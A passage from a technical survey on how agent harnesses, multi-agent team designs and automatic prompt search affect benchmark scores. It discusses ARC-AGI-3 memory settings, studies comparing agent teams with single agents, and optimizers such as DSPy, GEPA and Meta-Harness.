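The model may also have been trained on the repairs, which is harder to rule out. This need not favor any harness, but it can hide real differences between them, since a model that has memorized a repair can reproduce it in any harness. High scores can also hide differences. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of the pool447 tasks that all three harnesses completed, so even a perfect harness could add only 5 to 7 points.

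Arjmandi's private tasks are the best check on this objection. Models solved only about half of them, and the contest problems were newer than the models' training data, yet neither model did detectably better on average in its vendor's harness. Liu and Han also tried DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks, where the three harnesses were within 2 points of each other, and on 150 data-analysis questions, where Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. In all of these tasks, the agent can reopen the files that contain its work, whereas in interactive games the harness may have to keep the only record of earlier moves.

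## ARC-AGI-3 and what the model is allowed to remember

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 turn-based games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn, the agent sees a board of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and picks one of up to seven actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. It has to play to find out what the actions do and how to win. In one game, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player needs ghosts to hold switches open. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels build on rules from earlier ones.

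The score compares the agent's number of actions with that of people playing for the first time. For each level the agent completes, it gets

(human actions / agent's actions)²

with a cap slightly above 1. If a typical successful person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 20, the level counts 25%, and with 100 actions it counts 1%. Level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, level 3 three times, and so on. An agent that matches people on the first three levels of a six-level game and then gets stuck therefore scores 6/21, or 29%. Thinking and tool calls cost no actions.

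ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition. At release, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private set.

### Two harnesses for the same games

In these games, the agent often cannot see an earlier board again, so it depends on what the harness keeps.

ARC Prize's Standard harness sends the model a text record of past boards and the model's visible replies, but leaves out the private reasoning it wrote before each reply. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest turns. One board takes 4,096 characters, so the record holds about 40 boards at most, and a single late level can take a person 50 moves. The prompt says the model can include any information for later turns in its reply, but the harness eventually drops these notes too unless the model keeps restating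 them.

The Provider Adapter harness instead uses each model provider's features for long conversations. It keeps the model's reasoning between turns, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts old turns.

In May 2026, when only the first kind of result existed, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and attributed the failures to the models. Opus 4.7 would notice that an action rotated an object but not work out what the rotation was for. In another game, it won the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then kept that theory on the second level.

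In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. It also truncated the record as it grew, removing the oldest moves. OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The experiment changed both settings together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

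### GPT-6 Astra with and without its past reasoning

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results from both harnesses on the semi-private games (costs to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,100 | 98.6% | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,300 | 98.4% | $18,100 |
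| High | 54.8% | $40,700 | 99.9% | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,100 | 98.4% | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,200 | 98.0% | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,800 | 96.7% | $23,500 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. ARC Prize runs each setup only once, so the small differences within the Adapter column could easily be noise, but the gap between the columns is far too large to be noise. The Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, but a run at high effort still cost about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 per game plus $5 for each one they completed.

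With the Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Both the harness and the model contributed, because even with the Standard harness Astra scored higher than the 7.8% GPT-5.6 Sol had reached on the same set two months earlier. Reports of the result tended to credit one cause. For example, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits only the harness.

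Astra partly made up for the missing reasoning with unusually good notes. It invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "retract10 to 2" for a planned change to one of the mechanisms. A stronger model can choose better what to write down, but it still has to learn the rules of a new game by playing it. Training can't build those rules into the weights in advance, the way it could build in "think step by step".

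### Facts that can be looked up again

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, tested when dropping old turns does harm. He generated 200 short scenarios in which the model sees a fact early on, performs routine steps, and later needs the fact to choose among ten options. In one version, the model could spend an extra step to look the fact up again, and in the other it could not. One harness kept the full history and the other kept only the latest 24,000 tokens, by which time the fact had dropped out. The table gives the number of successes out of 200:

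| Model and harness | Fact can be looked up again | Fact cannot be looked up again |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, full history | 200 | 200 |
| GPT-6 Luna, latest turns only | 200 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, full history | 198 | 200 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, latest turns only | 200 | 0 |

Truncation did not reduce GPT-6 Luna's success rate when the fact was recoverable, but lowered it by 92.5 percentage points when it wasn't (90% interval for the difference, 89.5 to 95.5). Its 15 successes in the unrecoverable case are close to the 20 expected from guessing. Claude Haiku scored zero there because it declined to choose an option. This drop was bound to happen, since a model cannot use a fact that has been removed. The more useful finding is that both models reliably looked up the removed fact whenever they could.

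Truncation did not save money either. Providers charge much less for input that repeats the start of an earlier call, and dropping the oldest turns changes that start. When GPT-6 Luna could look the fact up again, the truncated runs used fewer tokens overall but cost four times as much as runs that kept the full history.

Notes and summaries helped only when they happened to include the right fact. Instructing GPT-6 Luna to carry forward useful context raised its success rate from 7.5% to 28.5%. In an exploratory test, a harness with both summaries and notes succeeded 92% of the time when the model had derived the fact from clues, but only 43% of the time when it had just seen the fact. The model was apparently more likely to keep its own conclusions than details with no obvious use yet.

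### Dividing up a 63-point gap

Lencevicius also tried to separate the two settings that OpenAI had changed together. He ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games, starting from the Standard harness and changing one component at a time:

| Game | Standard: drop old turns, invite notes | Summarise old turns, invite notes | Summarise, no invitation | Provider Adapter: summarise, retain reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
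| FT09 | 18.1 | 100.0 | 18.1 | 100.0 |
| SB26 | 5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| R11L | 6.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| CD82 | 6.9 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 73.0 |
| Average | 9.2 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 71.8 |

When the model was invited to take notes, replacing truncation with summaries closed 86% of the 63-point gap without retained reasoning. Without that invitation, summaries closed only 43%, and retaining reasoning closed the other 57%. Notes and retained reasoning may therefore partly substitute for each other, although Lencevicius did not test them together.

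These shares are very uncertain because each score comes from a single run. Two runs of the Standard harness on FT09 scored 58 and 18. Another FT09 run, with summaries and no invitation, scored 71 before its summary requests came back empty. Lencevicius raised the limit on summary length and replaced that run with one that scored 18. If the original run counted instead, the share from retained reasoning would fall from 57% to 35%.

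He also chose games on which the Adapter was already known to do much better, so the total gap is weak evidence about other games. Still, summaries alone raised the score on all four, which his choice of games did not guarantee. In ARC Prize's own runs of the same model on all 25 public games, the Adapter won nine and the Standard harness none.

### Complete logs and programs that predict the next board

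A harness can also let the agent look up old boards. In *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the software appended every action, the agent's plan and the resulting board to a text file. A coding agent could search the file with ordinary commands or a Python script, so nobody had to decide in advance what would matter. In one game, the agent wrote a script that replayed its past moves in its own simulation and compared the predicted boards with the recorded ones.

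On the public games, the log raised scores by an average of 18.0 points over the same coding agent without it, and by at least 15.7 points for each of the three models. The baseline was already fairly strong, since it had about 250,000 tokens of context and could save boards or notes in its own files. Extra tools for writing notes added little once the full log was available. Claude Fable 5 reached 97.4%, but this was the better of two runs, and scores varied considerably between runs.

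*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to write its theory of the game as a program that predicts the next board. The harness checks the program against every recorded move and reports mismatches. The agent can then use the program to search for a plan without taking any actions in the game. When the agent carries out the plan, the harness stops it at the first board that differs from the prediction.

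On the public games, Schema raised Claude Fable 5 from 58.7% in Claude Code to 99.2%. The researchers also removed parts of the harness, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete harness | 72.9% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Theory written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No stop at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

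In one level, the player runs on energy and can use each refuelling station only once. Without the stop, the agent assumed it could reuse them. It made 42 more moves after the first wrong prediction, returned to a station it had already used and ran out of energy.

Schema's first announcement, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had reported results from a more generous procedure. That procedure ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, used Fable 5 to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the higher score.

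Another experiment from July 2026 suggests that strong models can manage without such a program. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of a coding agent on the public games. All could run Python, but the simplest had to maintain only a written description of the game. The second version added a program, the third added regular requests to simplify it, and the fourth added exact checks against past boards.

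| Model and effort | Description only | Plus program | Plus simplification | Plus exact checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | | | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 96.0 | | | 98.8 |

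The GPT-5.6 Sol runs used a newer version of the harness, so their results can only be compared fairly within a row. The version with exact checks always ranked first, but a better model or more reasoning often made a larger difference. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels with just a written description. It used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline and less than a third as many weighted tokens as the version with checks.

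Some of the narrower leads could be due to chance, because each version played each game once. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the version with checks scored 5 on a game where the simplest version scored 91. That one game shifts the average by 3.4 points, more than the 2.3-point gap between the two versions' averages.

Differences between the tests may explain why Rodionov's results seem to conflict with the 14 points that Schema lost when its agent wrote in prose. Schema's search and checking tools are built around the program, so an agent without one also loses the use of those tools. Rodionov's simplest agent could still write short scripts when needed. The tests also used different models, and Schema's covered only the longest games.

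All these results come from public games, which were available before GPT-5.6 Sol's release and may have been in its training data. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but a model might still recognise a board. He also had to block agents from searching the web or practising on a second copy of the game.

### The jump from 30% to 100%

In August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent AVO had scored 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5, up from a "30% model baseline". NVIDIA had first used AVO to speed up programs for graphics chips. AVO keeps a persistent memory, and a supervisor watches the run and can intervene if progress stalls.

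The gap between the two figures can't be attributed to AVO alone, because the test conditions also differed. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the 30.2% for a run on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's own harness, at high reasoning effort. AVO played the public games with code tools and a different effort setting. According to news.baeke.info (2026), NVIDIA acknowledges that the numbers are not directly comparable.

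It isn't clear which set of games is easier. ARC Prize's original paper describes the public set as easier, while its current testing policy describes it as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also compares scores from different sets, since GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% is from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% is from the semi-private ones.

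A gain of this size is still possible on a single set of games. Zeng and colleagues report public scores of 1.2% to 20.2% in the official harness and 86.1% to 99.2% in Schema, for the same four combinations of model and effort. It is harder to tell how much AVO's own memory and supervisor contributed. VISTA, a harness that shows the model images of the board, had already completed all 183 public levels with Claude Opus 5, using 7,542 actions compared with AVO's 6,624. NVIDIA also based AVO's interface to the games partly on VISTA's design.

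### Which harness makes a fair test

ARC Prize originally allowed only a minimal harness on its official leaderboard because it wanted to compare all models under the same conditions and to measure the model's intelligence without the ingenuity of the people who designed the harness. In an early trial, a harness that researchers had built around three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game, but left it at 0% on another. A high score with such a harness can therefore reflect how well its designers' ideas happen to fit a game.

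OpenAI argues that every test measures a model together with its harness. It trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and its products keep that reasoning. A harness that deletes it tests a setup few customers use, so OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its own products use.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted part of this argument. The Decoder reports that he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every user of a company's models. He acknowledged that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, but he considers that acceptable if testers report the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses under separate labels.

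Comparing models with humans is fairer when the models keep their earlier reasoning, because the people who set the baseline could remember what they were thinking a minute earlier. The minimal harness is still useful for comparing models with each other, because it gives every company's model the same memory limits. With the Adapter, a higher score may come from a better model or from better compaction, and an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed.

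A minimal harness also involves choices that can affect the scores. When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8, it changed the prompt to invite the model to carry notes forward. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. Their scores therefore come from a slightly different test.

Chollet's distinction is also hard to apply to the newer harnesses. PRO-LONG's log works in any game, and Fox and colleagues used it to raise scores on NetHack, a long dungeon game, by up to 2.2 times. But they developed it with ARC-AGI-3 in mind. ARC Prize has also run Astra in PRO-LONG, and the model wrote its own maze solver and a program to predict guards' movements. ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter.

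## Teams of agents compared with one agent

A harness can also split a task among several agents, each with its own instructions and context window. In most teams all the agents run on the same frozen model, so any gain has to come from how they divide the work, what they tell each other and how much they spend. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compare a single agent with four team designs:

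- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and the software joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralized:** one agent, the orchestrator, hands out subtasks, reads the results and writes the answer.
- **Decentralized:** every agent exchanges messages with every other agent over several rounds until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the work, but the other agents can also write to each other.

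Debate is a decentralized design. Each agent answers the question, reads the other answers and revises its own. A vote usually settles any remaining disagreement.

### A merger question in a centralized team

Suppose an analyst asks how a planned merger will affect a company. A single agent searches the news, then the company's official filings, and follows up one lead at a time. In a centralized team, the orchestrator splits the question into three parts. One agent reads news and regulators' decisions, a second reads the filings, and a third estimates the effect on operations. Each fills its own context window with search results and sends back a short summary. The orchestrator compares the summaries, asks the agents for more information if two conflict, and writes the answer.

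The searches run at the same time, no single context window has to hold all the results, and the orchestrator can catch mistakes. These advantages matter most for broad questions. The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* gives the example of listing every board member of the 65 information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent has to work through the companies one at a time, and its context window may fill up before it finishes.

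Anthropic built its Research feature as a centralized team in 2025, with Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 doing the searches. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, the team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in relative terms on Anthropic's internal tests and used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* adds that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from using more tokens, which a single agent could also do, at least until its context window is full.

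### 260 configurations on similar budgets

Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of spending. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each as a single agent and in the four team designs, on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations. Prompts and tools were the same for every design, and the budget averaged about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The table gives the average score of the single agent and the relative change with two of the team designs:

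| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
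| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

Teams' largest gain over a single agent was 28 percentage points, on financial analysis, and their largest loss was 40 points, on planning. Decentralized teams did best on web research, but their relative gain of 9.2% was only 3 points. Averaged over all benchmarks and designs, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%).

The planning tasks show why a team can do worse. To craft a wall from diorite, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary because the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory. The messages about them still used up budget. Financial questions are easier to divide because one agent can study costs without waiting for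 another to finish with revenue.

A widely quoted result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not of how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% for single agents, and centralized teams failed about as often as single agents. The independent design was also unusually weak because its agents did not even vote.

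The budgets were only roughly equal. Centralized teams averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for single agents, and the paper does not describe the software enforcing a token limit during each attempt.

### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also derived a rule for when to use a team: adding agents stops paying once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The rule comes from a regression that predicts a system's score from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. With all variables on a standard scale, the predicted effect of adding agents is proportional to

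0.040 − 0.236 × s

where s is the single agent's score. The effect is zero at s = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to an accuracy of about 45%.

The evidence for this threshold is fairly weak. The regression explained 37% of the variation in scores on held-out data (cross-validated R² = 0.373), but a simpler version using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%.

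The main idea, that teams help less as the single agent gets better, rests on the second coefficient. It is statistically significant if the 260 combinations count as independent observations, but they come from only six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this with cluster-robust standard errors, it was no longer significant. They still call the rule their most robust finding, because the coefficient for the single agent's score remained significant. But that coefficient is positive, which means that systems of all kinds score higher where a single agent scores higher, not that teams help less there.

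The rule has had some success at prediction. The regression picked the best design for 87% of held-out combinations, although these came from the same six benchmarks. In 15 of 16 cases on software repair and command-line tasks, the 45% threshold correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. The scores compared in each case were based on 20 tasks each and had a margin of error of about 20 points.

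### A test on customer service

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (October 2026), Yang and Shi tested the rule on a kind of work that Kim and colleagues had left out. Yang and Shi had published their plan in advance. A language model played a customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company, and the agent had to solve the customer's problem within the company's written policy. In the team version, the orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent made all the tool calls, and a third agent advised on policy.

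For each combination of model and company, the team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent had needed in a fairly long conversation (the 75th percentile). It still scored 28 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from −44 to −12. Of the 13 combinations that passed the basic technical checks, the team did worse in 12 and tied in one. These are the three in which the single agent scored below 45%:

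| Model and company | Single agent | Team, change in points | Team without a token limit | Tokens without a limit, relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, telecom | 32.7% | −13.3 | −10.0 | 2.6 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0% | −22.0 | +0.7 | 5.5 times |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | +2.7 | +1.3 | 2.7 times |

The rule predicts a gain in the first two rows, where the limited team clearly lost. The third row is too close to the 45% threshold to count for or against the rule. When a different model simulated the customer in that row, the team gained 10 points, so results near the threshold may depend on the simulated customer.

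About three quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. A customer reveals information gradually, which makes the task hard to divide in advance, and the orchestrator had to plan again before each new assignment. The extra agents didn't noticeably reduce wrongful changes to the database, though preventing these was the main reason to expect a benefit.

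The team was also seriously flawed because the orchestrator never saw the tool definitions, which only the database agent had. As a result, 13% of its orders to make changes named a tool that did not exist, and another 19% used the wrong input names. The database agent carried out only 25% of the orders exactly as written, far below the 90% that Yang and Shi had required. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the definitions raised this to 13 of 18 orders, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with the fix.

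As a control, Yang and Shi gave a single agent the same cycle of planning and reviewing as the team, with the same token limit. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on telecom problems, this agent scored 36.0%, about the same as the ordinary single agent, while the team scored 12.0%. Planning and reviewing therefore did not cause the team's lower score. But this agent could see the tool definitions, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from dividing the work and how much came from the flaw.

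The experiment also does not show whether teams help less as models improve. Plotting gains against single-agent scores is misleading, because a lucky run by the single agent both raises its score and shrinks the team's apparent gain. Yang and Shi avoided this by measuring each model's ability on the other two companies, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a steep decline in gains or no decline.

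### One agent in every role

If all the agents use the same model, one agent may be able to play every part. Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, took workflows designed for several agents and ran them as one conversation. At each step, the software added the next role's instructions to the end of the conversation and kept everything before them. These are the scores of GPT-4o mini with one set of workflows:

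| Benchmark | Separate agents | One agent in all roles |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.1 | 91.1 |
| MBPP | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| MATH | 55.6 | 53.8 |
| HotpotQA | 72.1 | 68.4 |
| DROP | 83.1 | 81.1 |

The single agent did slightly worse than the separate agents on four of the six. With a second, more compact set of workflows, it matched or slightly beat them on all six.

A single conversation can also be cheaper, because the provider can reuse its computations for the earlier text instead of processing that text again for each agent. Xu and colleagues calculated that the GPT-4o mini cost of the first set on HotpotQA would fall from $1.44 to $0.53, but they assumed ideal reuse and did not measure the costs. When they ran the open-weight model Qwen3 8B on their own software, the single conversation took about as long as separate calls.

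Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, combined three or four agents into one model call with a labelled section for each role. This cut token use by 54% on average and changed accuracy by −2 to +4 points on three benchmarks. The coding test checked only whether the program had valid syntax, so it is weak evidence about quality.

According to Li, such a replacement is possible when the agents use the same model, work in an order that can be written as a sequence, and keep no information from each other. A writer and a critic who take turns meet these conditions. Li excludes agents that sample answers independently, because in a single conversation each would see the previous answers, as well as debates between opponents and teams that mix models.

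### What six team designs cost

In June 2026, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six published team designs with a single agent. All used GPT-4.1 and had access to the same tools. The table shows averages over three runs on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks in reasoning, coding and question answering:

| System | Accuracy | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 |
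| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,700 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,700 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,700 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,600 |

Only EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' prompts, beat the single agent in all three runs, and no other design beat it in any. About 65 of EvoAgent's roughly 100 additional correct answers per run came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. The three designs that used the fewest tokens each used less than half as many as the single agent, which may partly explain their lower scores.

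The averages don't show how much results vary between tasks. Debate raised the score on short programming tasks from 85.0% to 94.7% but lowered it on competition mathematics from 48.9% to 27.8%. A team can also abandon a correct answer during discussion. In one ChatEval run on GSM8K, Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the team's final one on 371 problems. The discussion corrected 6 wrong answers and changed 36 right ones to wrong ones.

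Results on GAIA, a set of research tasks that require tools, depended on the model. With GPT-4.1, Jarvis solved 46.7% and the single agent 37.6%. With Qwen3 32B, every team did worse than the single agent. Each result comes from a single run on 165 tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Fu and colleagues did not include self-consistency, a low-compute alternative to debate that takes a vote over independent samples. Huang and colleagues, whose experiments on self-correction appeared earlier, found that voting beat debate on GSM8K when both used the same number of answers. Yang and Shi cite a broader comparison from 2024 in which self-consistency often beat debate when both used the same number of tokens. Debate may therefore score higher than a single answer mainly because it starts from several answers.

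### How teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) classifies the ways teams of agents fail. Human annotators read transcripts of the teams' runs, described what went wrong, and refined their definitions until they applied them consistently. They identified 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification of the task or the roles, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Agreement between annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A high kappa shows that people can apply the labels consistently, but not that fixing a labelled fault would have made the run succeed.

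Kim and colleagues built on these groups to count errors in their own experiments. Centralized teams left out needed context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. But teams also made errors that a single agent cannot make, such as misreading another agent's message. These errors occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which have the most complicated communication rules.

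Even a small loss in communication can cancel the benefit of extra agents. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) analyses this mathematically for yes-or-no questions. Suppose three agents are each right 55% of the time and make independent errors. A majority vote is then right 57.5% of the time. If one message in five reaches the orchestrator with its answer reversed, each vote it receives is right only 53% of the time, and the majority is right 54.5% of the time. The team does slightly worse than one agent and costs three times as much.

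Shared errors also reduce the benefit. If all three agents always make the same mistakes, the vote is right 55% of the time, however clear their messages are. Copies of one model are likely to share many errors. Liu and colleagues add that a team has to beat a single agent given the whole budget. They tested their predictions only in simulations that follow the theory's own assumptions, so the theory is better at explaining possible causes than at predicting a real team's score.

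### Where a team still has an advantage

A team is most useful when the parts of a task don't depend on each other and the combined material is too long for one context window. This is true of searching for information about 65 companies, but usually not of repairing one program. A team can also finish sooner because its agents work at the same time, which may justify using one even if the answer is no better. Separate agents are also necessary when they must not see each other's information.

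Using different models in a team should reduce shared errors, but evidence of a benefit is limited. Xu and colleagues tested automatically designed workflows that mixed GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the reading test DROP, the mixed team scored 85.5, between the best workflow using only GPT-4o mini (83.1) and the best using only Haiku (87.5). Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. The centralized teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while the decentralized teams scored 2.0 points higher.

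Which model gets which role in a mixed team may also matter. In the web research tests, centralized teams did better with strong searchers and a weak orchestrator than with the reverse, for all three companies' models. Anthropic's 2025 system used its stronger model as the orchestrator. The two systems differed in many other ways, so both arrangements are worth trying before paying for the stronger model in either role.

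## Meta-Harness and other automatic searches for prompts and workflows

People designed nearly all the prompts, harnesses and teams in the cases so far. A person can try only a few variants by hand, so there may be better designs that nobody has thought of. Since about 2022, researchers have looked for them with programs that write and score many variants.

In such a search, the model M stays frozen and the harness H varies. H can be anything from one instruction to a whole program. The aim is to find the harness with the highest expected score r on the tasks x that it will meet in use:

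H* = arg max over H of E[r(M, H, x)]

Nobody can measure that expectation directly, so the search uses the average score on a development set, a limited sample of tasks with known answers. A separate test set, which the search does not use, shows how much of the improvement carries over to new tasks.

### From single prompts to whole programs

The first automatic methods had a language model write candidate prompts, usually for a single model call, and kept the ones that scored best. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) extended this to programs with several calls. The developer declares each step's inputs and outputs, such as "question -> answer", and connects the steps in Python. An optimizer then runs the program on training questions. When the final answer is right, it saves each step's input and output as a worked example for that step's prompt, much as Medprompt saves GPT-4's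 own reasoning.

With DSPy, GPT-3.5's score rose from 33% to 82% on grade-school mathematics and from 32% to 46% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. The programs that reached the higher scores also used techniques such as chain of thought, so the automatic choice of examples explains only part of the gain.

### One update step of GEPA

GEPA, the method of Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, rewrites the instructions themselves. Their HotpotQA workflow searches once, summarises what it found, and then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for that query only named the input and output fields. Suppose a question asks for the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, and the first search has found an article about one small parish there. An update could go like this:

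1. The software runs the current prompt on a small batch of, say, three questions. For the Madeira question, the model writes a query that merely rephrases the question, so the second search finds nothing new. One of the three answers is right.
2. The scoring program returns each score with a written explanation, such as which article is still missing.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the record of the runs and the explanations, and writes a new prompt. It adds a rule: if the summary covers a small parish but the question is about the wider region, search for the region.
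4. The software runs the new prompt on the same three questions. If two answers are now right, the prompt joins the pool of candidates, and the software scores it on a larger validation set. Otherwise the software discards it.

The rule about the parish comes from a prompt that GEPA actually produced, while the batch and its scores are only an illustration.

GEPA also keeps prompts that do well on only a few tasks. If prompt A solves the first two of three validation tasks and prompt B solves only the third, B has the lower average but is the best on one task. GEPA therefore picks B as the starting point for the next update one time in three. In a test on four benchmarks, this method gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 points when GEPA always updated the prompt with the best average.

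Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average test score from 53.0% to 65.2%, while the best earlier optimizer in the comparison reached 59.1%. Over 40% of GEPA's gain came from HotpotQA, where the score rose from 38% to 69%. With the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA reached 54.9%, compared with 48.9% for reinforcement learning with low-rank adaptation, which used about six times as many attempts. However, a variant of GEPA that merges prompts lowered Qwen's score on one instruction-following test from 36.9% to 28.2%.

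In GEPA, a person sets the order of the steps. *FLOWBOT* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) also lets a language model add, remove and merge steps. Its method started without a workflow and averaged 69.8% on four of GEPA's benchmarks, about the same as the merging variant of GEPA with hand-built workflows (68.7%). Its scores stopped improving after a few batches of examples. The paper also reports that ADAS, an earlier workflow search, averaged 67.2% with GPT-4o mini on six benchmarks, while a direct prompt averaged 72.8%.

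### How Meta-Harness searches

One evaluation of a harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of prompts, tool calls and outputs. According to Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, earlier optimizers worked from 100 to 30,000 tokens of feedback per step, often just scores or summaries. Meta-Harness, released in March 2026, saves everything to files and lets a coding agent choose what to read. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. The algorithm is simple:

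1. Run a few existing harnesses on the development tasks with the frozen model.
2. Save each harness's code, scores and complete execution traces in a folder.
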